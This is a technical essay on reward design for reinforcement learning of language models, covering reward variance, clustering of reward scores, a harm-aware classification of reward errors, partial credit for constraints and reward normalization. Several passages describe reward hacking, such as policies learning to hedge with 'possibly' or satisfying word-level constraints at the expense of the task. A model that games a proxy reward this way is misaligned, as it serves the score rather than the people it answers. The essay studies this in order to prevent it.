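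A second version of the analysis uses normally distributed noise, because real reward models fail to distinguish some good answers from bad ones. The binary reward then has a higher average of discriminative ability and specificity at every noise level and every tolerance below 1, though its advantage shrinks toward zero as the noise disappears.

However, that average gives equal weight to two different failures. Suppose the gap between good and bad answers is twice the standard deviation of the noise. The raw reward orders 92% of unequal pairs correctly and reverses 8%. With a threshold halfway between the groups, the binary reward orders 71% correctly and reverses only 2.5%, but it ties the remaining 27%, which are pairs the policy should learn from.

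### Grouping answers by repeated scoring

Real prompts don't come with a known threshold, and many have more than two levels of quality. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore sort each prompt's sampled answers into groups during training, without retraining the reward model:

1. The reward model scores each answer four more times with dropout, switching off a random 2% of the network's units each time. The standard deviation of these scores, $\hat\sigma_i$, serves as the uncertainty of answer $i$'s reward.
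2. For each pair of answers, the algorithm estimates the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount $\Delta$. It treats the difference as normally distributed, with mean $\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j$ and variance $\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2$, where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated reward.
3. Hierarchical clustering merges answers into larger and larger groups. It stops when any further merger would put together two answers whose probability of being equivalent is below a limit $p^*$.
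4. The groups receive consecutive whole numbers as rewards, in order of their average score.

The tests with two Skywork reward models used $\Delta=10$ and $p^*=0.8$. As an example, four answers might score 20, 13.5, 6 and −15, each with an uncertainty of 2. The first two have an 89% chance of being equivalent, so they merge. The second and third have an 81% chance, also above the 80% threshold, but the first and third have only an 8% chance, so the third answer can't join the group. The final rewards are 3, 3, 2 and 1. The gap of 6.5 becomes zero, and the gaps of 7.5 and 21 both become 1. A smooth order-preserving transformation could also change the gaps, but it would not create ties.

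The extra scoring increases GRPO's average running time by 15%. The method requires values of $\Delta$ and $p^*$ that suit each reward model's scale, and the researchers chose theirs using only 13 handwritten prompts. Dropout gives a rough estimate of uncertainty, since developers usually train reward models without it. Averaging the dropout scores without grouping them did not improve the reward models, so the gains below come from the grouping.

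### Questions with several right answers

The Ties section of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test whether a reward model separates useful from spurious variance. It has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Malik and colleagues explain that the push toward correct answers in RLHF should be stronger than the push toward less variety among them.

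This test still allows considerable oversensitivity, because the scores of correct answers can spread out as long as the gap below them is wider. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore also measured discriminative ability and specificity on the same prompts, after rescaling each prompt's scores to a common scale and setting the tolerance at 0.10. The table gives percentages before and after clustering.

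| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark's own Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Together, the first two columns of numbers are good evidence that strong reward models are oversensitive. Skywork V1 orders 99% of unequal pairs correctly, but it gives most pairs of equally good answers scores that differ by more than the tolerance.

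The evidence for clustering as a remedy is more mixed. It raised specificity for all four reward models, but GRM lost 14 points of discriminative ability. The benchmark's own score fell every time, mainly because a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails the accuracy test for that prompt. A simpler remedy, splitting the answers at their median score, did much worse, cutting discriminative ability to 66–68%, because it puts half the answers in each group regardless of their quality.

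### Teaching a policy to hedge

An imperfect score on a benchmark matters only if it leads to a worse policy. To test this under controlled conditions, Viswanathan and colleagues trained two reward models to have a spurious preference for noncommittal words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They sampled answers to instruction-following prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the preference pairs compared a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style. In the rest, the answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the hedged one was preferred. These spurious pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for the other.

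Policies trained on the raw rewards first became better at following instructions, then got worse as training continued. This order fits the noise model, in which the spurious share of the variance grows as correct answers become more common. At 20%, the policy came to hedge heavily, and its answers became less correct. By step 112, it answered a riddle with a string of "possibly". Correctness also declined at 10%, but less sharply.

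With clustered rewards, the policy learned to hedge a little but stayed correct. Its answer to the riddle was the same at step 112 as at step 64. Clipping extreme rewards worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

The experiment also suggests that noise does more harm when it favors a feature many answers share. The theory treats $\eta$ as an independent random amount for each answer, and a language model can't easily learn a general habit from that. Hedging appears in many answers, so small rewards for it add up across prompts. Clustering can remove such a preference only where the reward gaps it creates are small. If a reward model consistently scored hedged answers far above equally correct unhedged ones, the answers would end up in different groups and the bias would remain.

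### Eight pairs of training setups

In the main training experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using the four public reward models and sampling eight answers per prompt. Half of the 60,000 prompts were ordinary user requests, and the other half came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets. The team compared raw and clustered rewards under a weak KL penalty (0.01) and a stronger one (0.05), with three runs of each setup. They then tested the policies on GSM8K and MATH for mathematics and IFEval for instruction following.

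Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. Ten improvements and no significant declines are unlikely to be luck, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the same trained policies were tested on all three benchmarks.

Some changes counted as "no significant difference" were large. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 under clustering. One of the three runs had collapsed into answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3. This kind of failure was more common with raw rewards.

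Much of the benefit of clustering seems to come from limiting the harm that training does to the policy. The policy scored 47.2 on MATH before training. Training on raw GRM rewards with the weak penalty lowered this to 39.5, while clustered rewards lowered it only to 45.9. With Skywork V1 and the stronger penalty, both kinds of reward raised the score by about 5 points, to 51.9 and 52.6.

Skywork V2 gained the least specificity from clustering and also showed the fewest improvements in training. That fits the theory, but four reward models are too few to establish a relationship. All of the policies also started from the same language model and were trained with the same algorithm.

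### When ties remove the signal

Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretization may slow learning and so reduce a model's peak ability. If a reward has only two values and the policy succeeds on a prompt either 5% or 95% of the time, every answer receives the same reward in 66% of groups of eight sampled answers, and those groups contribute no reward gradient.

At 95%, losing the signal may do little harm, because most of what the raw reward adds could be spurious. At 5%, the harm depends on whether some failures are better than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends graded rewards on hard prompts for this reason. A solution that gets most of the way can then score above one that gets nowhere, which preserves a gradient even though both are wrong. The guide also warns that a graded reward is safe only to the extent that it tracks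 the real goal. For instance, a program that passes more tests may only be exploiting weak ones. Clustering can preserve partial credit by keeping several levels of quality, but it will discard that credit whenever the gaps between levels are small compared with $\Delta$.

*ReDit* (2025) reports that GRPO with discrete rewards often has vanishing or exploding gradients and, in contrast to clustering, proposes adding random noise to the rewards to break ties. This conflicts with clustering less than it appears to, because fresh random noise has no consistent pattern for a policy to learn, whereas an oversensitive reward model repeatedly favors the same features. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025), training on a schedule that moved between discrete and continuous rewards converged faster and more stably than training on either type alone, which suggests that the best reward type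 may change as training progresses.

Giving every valid answer the same reward doesn't guarantee variety either. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on a purely binary reward can still collapse onto a few valid answers if the KL penalty is weak. A real network usually can't produce every valid answer in its original proportion while avoiding all invalid ones. Among the policies it can represent, those with the fewest invalid answers tend to concentrate heavily on a few valid ones. When the penalty is weak, their small advantage in validity outweighs the loss of variety.

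### Useful variance as a refinement

An advocate of reward variance could accept most of this argument. The useful part of the variance cannot exceed the total, so a reward model with very little total variance is a slow teacher on either view. The argument changes how to interpret high variance, which is a good sign only if enough of it separates better answers from worse ones. Razin and colleagues' own combined measure of variance and accuracy goes some way toward making this distinction.

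Removing spurious variance doesn't always lower total variance. If the Wimbledon reward model scored both correct answers 1 and the wrong one 0, its variance would rise from 0.150 to 0.160, and all of it would be useful.

Separating useful from spurious variance is harder than measuring total variance, because it requires knowing which answers are equally good as well as having the reward model's scores for the policy's answers. This is much harder to judge when a prompt asks for an essay or advice than when it asks for a color of the rainbow. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended prompts, found that reward models agree less with human ratings when answers are similar in quality. This is a reason to distrust small gaps between scores, but the paper proposes training reward models to make finer distinctions. If people do have real preferences among such answers, clustering them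 together would discard differences that a better reward model could teach the policy.

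## The case for judging each reward error by its effect on learning

Shang and colleagues call any disagreement between the proxy reward and the ground truth reward a reward error, and they classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on the rise in ground truth reward. They prove that an error can make a policy learn faster even when it hides a real difference in quality, as when a clustering method groups a mediocre answer with bad ones. The same error can be benign for one policy and harmful for another, because its effect depends on which answers gain probability during training.

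### Which answers gain probability

The theory uses a linear softmax policy. Each answer $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the trainable weights $\theta$. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward in very small steps, without a KL penalty. The logit of an answer then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

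The first term is the answer's probability times its advantage, scaled by the squared length of its feature vector. The sum is the effect of the other answers through shared features. An answer with a positive advantage raises the logits of answers with similar features and lowers those of answers whose features point the opposite way. If the feature vectors all have length one and are at right angles, the sum is zero and the policy behaves like a tabular one.

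In the paper's simulations, the policy chooses among five answers. In one setting, the best answer has a ground truth reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad answers have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15% each. The average reward is 0, so each answer's advantage equals its reward. When the answers' features are unrelated, the mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best answer's rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best answer loses probability at first, even though it has the highest advantage.

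### Two kinds of benign error

An answer that scores below the policy's average has a negative advantage, so training lowers its logit. With exact gradients, the average proxy reward never falls, so an answer that starts below the average stays below it. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives one of the three bad answers −0.5 instead of −1. The average rises to 0.075, so the answer's advantage is still clearly negative and its probability still falls.

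This depends on the policy. If a weaker policy has an average reward of −0.9, the bad answer's score of −0.5 is above average, so the answer gains probability. The rule also fails if the answer shares features with high-scoring ones, which can raise its logit. An error that puts the best answer below the average is harmful because training lowers that answer's probability. Shang and colleagues use the first kind of benign error to build a "harm-aware" version of ranking accuracy.

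The second kind is a wrong reward for an answer that the policy hardly ever gives. With sampled gradients this is intuitive, since training rarely encounters the answer. Shang and colleagues prove it for exact gradients too, where every answer contributes to every step. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of answers with wrong rewards, $\Delta$ the largest error among them and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. Training on the proxy and training on the ground truth then produce policies within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$, as long as

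$$\pi_{\theta_0}(\mathcal Z)\;\le\;\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

The exponential appears because the probability of $\mathcal Z$ can grow at a rate of up to $4B^2$ times its current value, and because small differences between the two sets of weights can compound. The guarantee is therefore short-lived. For errors of size 2, unit features and a distance of 0.01, the affected answers must have a total initial probability below about one in 2 million for $T=1$ and one in 50 billion for $T=2$. A rare answer with a very high proxy reward can thus be harmless early on and dominate later.

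The bound concerns the total probability of the affected answers, which matters for language models because almost any single long answer is improbable. An error on one such answer is negligible, but an error on every answer that contains a certain word may not be, because together those answers can be probable.

### The pull of a mediocre answer

The beneficial error is a low score for a mediocre but likely answer. In the five-answer example, suppose the proxy gives the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad ones, and scores the others correctly. The average proxy reward is then −0.9, and only the best answer has a positive advantage. Solving the equations numerically for unrelated features gives the following results.

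| Time | Best answer, true reward | Ground truth reward | Best answer, mediocre scored −1 | Ground truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.60 | 12% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.70 | 59% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.9% | 0.76 | 95% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.80 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Under the true reward, the policy moves almost all its probability to the mediocre answer and keeps it there for a long time. The probability of the best answer falls to about 0.02% before it recovers, and the expected ground truth reward reaches 0.9 only after about 34,000 units of time. Under the wrong reward, it reaches 0.9 after about 17 units. If the best answer starts at 10% and the bad ones share 40%, the times are about 1,100 units under the true reward and 12 under the wrong one.

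However, training on the true reward works better until about time 12. Under the wrong reward, the ground truth reward falls at first, because the policy moves away from an answer worth 0.8 before it has found a better one. The error helps only if training lasts long enough and a reward of 0.8 isn't good enough.

It also requires the policy to give the best answer reasonably often. If the policy started out giving the best answer one time in a million, the proxy would score almost every sampled answer −1. The policy would barely change for a very long time and would miss the easy gain from 0 to 0.8.

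### How the proof works

Mei, Xiao and colleagues had already described this pull in 2020, but left open how strongly it could concentrate a policy on a mediocre answer. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) rules out the trap, provided that no action gains more probability in any update than the best action does. The example violates this condition at the first step.

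Shang and colleagues show how severe the trap can be. Let $p$ be the best answer's initial probability. They measure the time until the expected ground truth reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, where $\epsilon$ is smaller than the gap between the best and mediocre rewards. For unrelated features and a sufficiently small $p$,

$$t_{\text{true reward}}\;\ge\;c_1\,p^{-14/13},\qquad t_{\text{mediocre scored low}}\;\le\;c_2\,p^{-1}$$

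where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the rewards, the starting policy and $\epsilon$. The first time grows faster than the second as $p$ shrinks, so the difference between them has no upper limit. The proof has four steps:

1. As long as the average reward is below the mediocre answer's reward, the bad answers keep losing probability. At the start, nearly all of it goes to the mediocre answer, whose logit rises fastest.
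2. The best answer shrinks meanwhile. The proof bounds how slowly its probability can fall and how quickly the mediocre answer's can rise, and then divides one bound by the other. Each time the total probability of everything except the mediocre answer falls 128-fold, the best answer's probability at least halves.
3. This continues until everything except the mediocre answer has a total probability of order $p^{14/13}$. The gradient's length is at most proportional to that total, and the total can grow only at a rate proportional to its own square. Escape therefore takes time of order $p^{-14/13}$ or more.
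4. If the mediocre answer gets the lowest score, every answer except the best is below average from the start. The best answer's probability then grows at a rate at least proportional to its square, so the policy reaches the target in a time of order $1/p$.

The odd exponent comes from the constants in the second step. The best answer can fall by much more than the proof guarantees, as it does in the simulation.

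The theorem's conditions are far stricter than the simulation's. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it requires the bad answers to start with a total probability between 4% and 8%, and the best answer to start below about one in a million. Even then, the two bounds separate slowly, since each tenfold drop in $p$ multiplies the first by about 12 and the second by 10. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the first bound exceeds the second only when $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$. The theorem proves that the gap can grow without limit, but the evidence that it matters at ordinary probabilities comes from simulations. In the paper's simulations, the best answer starts at 5%, 10% or 15%, and the policy stalls with both sampled and exact gradients.

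Mei and Osband change the update rule, which is a possible alternative to using a deliberately wrong reward. In the limiting case of their method, the time a tabular policy takes to leave the neighborhood of a bad answer grows only logarithmically with the initial ratio between the answers' probabilities.

### Similar answers can remove the trap

Learning a mediocre answer can also help the policy learn the best one. For instance, an incomplete proof that uses the right method may share most of its features with a complete proof. Shang and colleagues repeat the simulation with the same starting probabilities and rewards, but they vary the inner product between the feature vectors of the best and mediocre answers and lengthen the best answer's vector to 1.5. The logit equation gives these initial rates of change under the true reward.

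| Features of the two answers | Inner product | Best answer's logit | Mediocre answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Similar | 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

With opposed features, every gain for the mediocre answer lowers the best answer's logit. The simulated policy stalls more severely, and the lower bound on the escape time grows faster as $p$ shrinks. From some starting points, the policy never gets past the mediocre reward, even though some weights would give the best answer a probability close to 1.

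With similar features, the policy in the simulation comes to favor the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the lengths of the feature vectors, the time under the true reward is then at most of order $1/p$. If the two answers are similar enough, a low score for the mediocre one becomes harmful, because pushing it down also holds back the best answer, and the policy never comes close to the maximum reward. Whether an error is beneficial therefore depends on how the network represents the answers, which a developer can't tell from the scores.

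### Harm without a wrong winner

The most familiar harmful error is to score a bad answer above the best one, which can cause reward hacking.

The second harmful error is less obvious. Suppose the likely answer in the example is as bad as the others, with a ground truth reward of −1, but the proxy gives it 0.8. The proxy still gives the best answer the highest score and never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Its only mistake is to score equally bad answers differently, which makes it oversensitive in Viswanathan and colleagues' sense.

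The policy follows the same path as before, because training uses only the proxy. By time 1,000, the average proxy reward has risen from 0 to 0.80, while the ground truth reward has fallen from −0.90 to almost −1. A developer who looked at these two curves would probably diagnose reward hacking and stop. Longer training would eventually lead the policy to the best answer, but only after tens of thousands of units of time. With the correct score for the bad answer, the policy would reach a ground truth reward of 0.9 in about 19 units.

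### Variance that collapses during training

Shang and colleagues point out that initial reward variance doesn't explain the difference in speed. In the five-answer example, initial reward variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 when the mediocre answer scores −1. A developer who chose the reward with the higher variance would get the one that takes 2,000 times as long to reach 0.9.

The true reward's variance is high at first because the policy often gives both the mediocre answer and the bad ones. Once the bad answers have almost disappeared, nearly every sample earns 0.8. When the best answer is rarest, the variance is below 0.0002. A vanishing gradient still causes the stall, but training itself creates the low variance.

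This is consistent with the theorems of Razin and colleagues, which do not imply that high initial variance makes training fast. It also shows a problem with the distinction between useful and spurious variance. All of the true reward's variance is useful by that definition, since it comes entirely from real differences in quality, yet most of it trains the policy to prefer mediocre answers to bad ones.

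### Partial credit for two constraints

This problem also arises with verifiable rewards when a task has several requirements. If an answer meets one of two requirements, the developer can give it half the reward or none. When only a complete answer is acceptable, partial credit gives a bad answer a middling score, and the theory predicts that the policy may get stuck producing such answers.

Shang and colleagues tested this with constraints from IFBench, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether an answer follows an instruction (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary user prompts, then trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps of GRPO with 96 sampled answers per prompt. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, while the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

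In one pair of constraints, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start, the policy satisfied one of these constraints far more often than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with all-or-nothing reward. In another pair, the answer had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The policy's initial probabilities of satisfying these two constraints were similar, and both rewards worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs.

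Partial credit can shift most of the positive advantage from complete answers to half-correct ones. Suppose one of the 96 answers satisfies both constraints, 48 satisfy only the easy one and 47 satisfy neither. With all-or-nothing reward, GRPO gives the complete answer an advantage of 9.7 and every other answer −0.1. If the half-correct answers earn a reward of 0.5, the complete answer's advantage falls to 2.8, and the half-correct answers get 0.9 each, or 44 in total. If training continues until all 96 answers satisfy only the easy constraint, they all earn 0.5 and the reward contributes no gradient.

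All-or-nothing reward also carries a serious risk. With the verb and alphabet pair, the policy learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the others, whereas partial credit reliably taught the easier one. Success depended on sampling enough complete answers, and results differed even between runs with the same random seed because GPU computations are not exactly repeatable.

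The paper's appendix also has counterexamples. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. Another required the answer to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. In both pairs, the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, but it learned both quickly with partial credit. All-or-nothing reward also worked for one of these pairs but failed for the other. A large difference in starting probabilities is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict that the policy will get trapped. The verb constraint, for example, appears both here and in the pair that trapped the policy. The theory suggests that shared features may explain why some pairs trap the policy and others don't, but the experiment didn't measure them.

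Developers of larger systems often choose partial credit. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the fraction of constraints satisfied, chosen to enrich the training signal, and notes that OLMo 3 uses the same method. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares GRPO-All, which apparently uses an all-or-nothing reward, with GRPO-Rate, which apparently rewards the pass rate. On prompts with several constraints, the two variants produced similar shares of answers that passed every test, at 41.5% and 42.5% in one set of results and 66.5% and 66.6% in another. Shang and colleagues used the same pair of constraints on every prompt, which may make a trap more likely than a varied dataset would.

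Training can switch between partial credit and all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues cite a study in which the initial policy almost never produced a complete answer. Starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing reward worked better there than using all-or-nothing reward throughout.

An answer can also satisfy every constraint and still be poor. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that this kind of training can lead a model to put the constraints ahead of the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that word-level constraints bring both the largest gains in constraint satisfaction and the largest drop in answer quality. Starting with a verb and following the alphabet are both word-level constraints, and Shang and colleagues measured only whether answers satisfied them. A policy that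 learned to satisfy both may have become worse at answering the prompt.

### What the theory leaves out

The theorems cover a single prompt, a linear softmax policy and exact gradients. A real network changes its features as it learns, so two answers that start out unrelated may become similar, or the reverse. When gradients are estimated from samples, the policy may never sample the best answer. The theorems also leave out the KL penalty and group normalization, which both change how strongly a policy concentrates on one answer.

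The restriction to one prompt may matter most, because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies training that treats the most common answer among a model's own samples as the correct label. It argues that wrong labels do damage only when the errors across a batch push the weights in the same direction. The errors it measured mostly did not, but the training runs used only one model, with two runs per reward. If the argument holds, a middling score for a bad answer to one prompt may do little harm, but the same mistake on thousands of prompts could trap the policy, as when the reward gives partial credit for an easy constraint that appears in every prompt.

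## Whether rescaling or normalizing rewards can restore a weak signal

One objection to the views so far is that low reward variance is only a matter of units, since a developer can change the reward model's scores before the training algorithm uses them. If a reward model ranks answers well but scores them close together, multiplying its scores by a large constant would seem to fix the low variance without any drawback.

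### What one multiplication does

With exact gradients and no KL penalty, multiplying every reward by $c$ makes the gradient $c$ times as long without changing its direction. The policy follows the same path $c$ times as fast, just as if the developer had raised the learning rate $c$-fold. In the three-answer example, multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 25 was enough to make it the faster teacher. If both models' scores are instead divided by their initial standard deviation, the two need almost the same time, about 2.5 units. Nearly all of the less accurate model's lead in that example therefore came from the scale of its rewards.

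With a KL penalty, the multiplication also changes the goal of training:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}=c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\lambda}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

Larger rewards therefore have the same effect as a higher learning rate combined with a smaller KL coefficient. In the earlier summary example, the optimal policy under the narrow-gap model misses the main point 27% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$. Multiplying the model's scores by 9 cuts that rate to about 0.01%, but so does lowering $\lambda$ to 0.011. Either way, the KL penalty also protects less against reward hacking.

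Adam removes most of the effect that rescaling rewards has on training speed. It divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the root-mean-square of that weight's recent gradients, so a constant factor appears in both and cancels. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this point about AdamW, a common variant, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Multiplying all rewards by 25 therefore hardly changes the speed if there is no penalty, and if there is one, it mainly weakens the penalty relative to the rewards.

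Scaling up the reward can still help on prompts with little reward variance, where Wang and colleagues found that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate. It shifts the balance toward the reward, as would smaller coefficients on those two terms.

### What a global factor leaves unchanged

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and the multiplication enlarges the errors in this estimate as much as the estimate itself. Wang and colleagues analyze a reward that is the sum of an answer's true average reward and random noise with standard deviation $\tau$. For $G$ sampled answers, they prove that the length of the true gradient, divided by the typical error of the estimate, is at most

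$$\sqrt{G}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{STD}[r]}{\tau}$$

Multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies both standard deviations by $c$, so the limit stays the same.

This limit can be tightened. The observed spread in the numerator includes the noise, so the fraction can never fall below 1. But the noise adds nothing to the expected gradient, and the same proof works with only the spread of the true rewards in the numerator. With eight answers and noise of 0.05, the ratio is then at most 28 for a true spread of 0.5 and 1.1 for a true spread of 0.02.

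A learned reward model's errors act much like this noise if they are unrelated from one answer to the next. If the errors favor answers that share a feature, such as hedging, sampling more answers doesn't average them out, and a larger reward scale makes the policy learn that feature faster.

Multiplying all rewards by a single factor also can't strengthen the signal from a weak prompt relative to the strong ones, because, like a higher learning rate, it scales the signal from every prompt equally. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, multiplying by 25 raises the second to 0.5 but the first to 12.5.

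The same difficulty arises within a prompt. Multiplying the narrow-gap model's scores by 9 makes the gap between its two summaries match the wide-gap model's. But it also gives the gibberish, which the policy produces once in 50 samples, an advantage of −8.4, compared with 0.6 for the faithful summary. If a batch contains gibberish, that one sample will dominate the update.

Razin and colleagues report that scaling the rewards did not change their trends in preliminary tests. They provide firmer evidence with a variant that equalized the reward models' average variance, where the original variance still predicted the gain in proxy reward. If the cause is how variance is distributed across prompts, multiplying all rewards by the same factor cannot change it.

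### Dividing by each prompt's own spread

GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. This could undo the handicap of Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate but flat reward model, which they tested with RLOO, a method without this division. The model's scores were shrunk without added noise, so dividing by their standard deviation would recover the original advantages. Implementations of GRPO add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the recovery is complete only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than the standard deviation.

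For right-or-wrong rewards, the division amounts to a change of objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. The expected reward is $p$, its gradient is $\nabla p$, and the reward standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With exact values, the normalized gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

Differentiating $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ confirms this. The arcsine contributes $1/\sqrt{1-p}$, the square root contributes $1/(2\sqrt p)$, and twice their product is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this result and similar ones for other methods in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Training only on the policy's correct samples, a form of rejection sampling, approximately maximizes $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately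 maximizes the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

The choice matters most when success is rare. If the correct answer has its own logit, the derivative of $p$ with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying this by the derivative of each objective gives the following gradients with respect to the logit.

| Objective | Gradient on the logit | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
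| $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.032 |
| $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Normalization reduces the vanishing gradient problem but doesn't eliminate it. If only the logit that sets $p$ changes, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,013 units of time without dividing by the reward's standard deviation and about 63 with it. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 1 million units without the division and about 2,000 with it.

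These figures assume that the algorithm knows $p$ exactly. In practice it estimates the standard deviation from the group, which sharply limits the benefit. A group contributes a reward gradient only if it has at least one right and one wrong answer, so with eight samples its observed success rate lies between 1/8 and 7/8, and the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is between 2.0 and 3.0. As Ge and colleagues point out, normalization can then favor one prompt over another by at most 1.5 to 1, whereas exact values would favor a prompt with $p=0.001$ over one with $p=0.5$ by about 16 to 1. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups. With eight samples, it gives an average gradient on the logit of only 0.0026 at $p=0.001$, far below the 0.032 in the table.

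With a learned reward model, the scaling factor has no such ceiling. If eight continuous scores all lie within 0.01 of each other, their standard deviation is at most 0.005, so dividing by it multiplies the differences between scores by at least 200.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective KL penalty from prompt to prompt. As with a global factor, dividing rewards by their standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying $\lambda$ by that standard deviation. A KL coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.025 on a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, but like 0.001 on one where it is 0.02. The policy may therefore move furthest from its starting point, relative to the reward it can gain, on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least between answers.

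### Which prompts should count more

On a single prompt, maximizing $p$ also maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, because one always rises with the other. With several prompts, the two objectives weight progress on each prompt differently. Raising a success rate from 1% to 6%, or from 94% to 99%, adds 0.29 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. Normalization therefore gives as much extra weight to very easy prompts as to very hard ones.

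Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes this bias by not dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the argument that the division gives more weight to prompts whose rewards are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0. The goal of raising the average success rate doesn't justify that extra weight.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives over plain $p$. They note that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same optimum under all of them, although the choice may affect the course of training. But the course of training matters to a developer with a limited training budget, and an objective that lets the policy start improving on hard prompts sooner could be worth some bias.

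### How normalization amplifies noise

Li and colleagues model each score from an unreliable reward as a true value plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on two prompts, and the true values have a spread of 0.5 on one and 0.02 on the other.

| | Wide prompt | Narrow prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true values | 0.2500 | 0.0004 |
| Variance of noise | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
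| Noise as a share of total | 1% | 86% |
| Average squared advantage, no division | 0.2525 | 0.0029 |
| Average squared advantage, normalized | 1 | 1 |

Without the division, the narrow prompt hardly matters, and noise makes up 2% of the two prompts' combined squared advantage. Normalization gives the prompts equal weight, which raises the noise share to 44%. It enlarges the narrow prompt's useful differences, but it enlarges the noise on that prompt by the same factor, and that noise has six times their variance.

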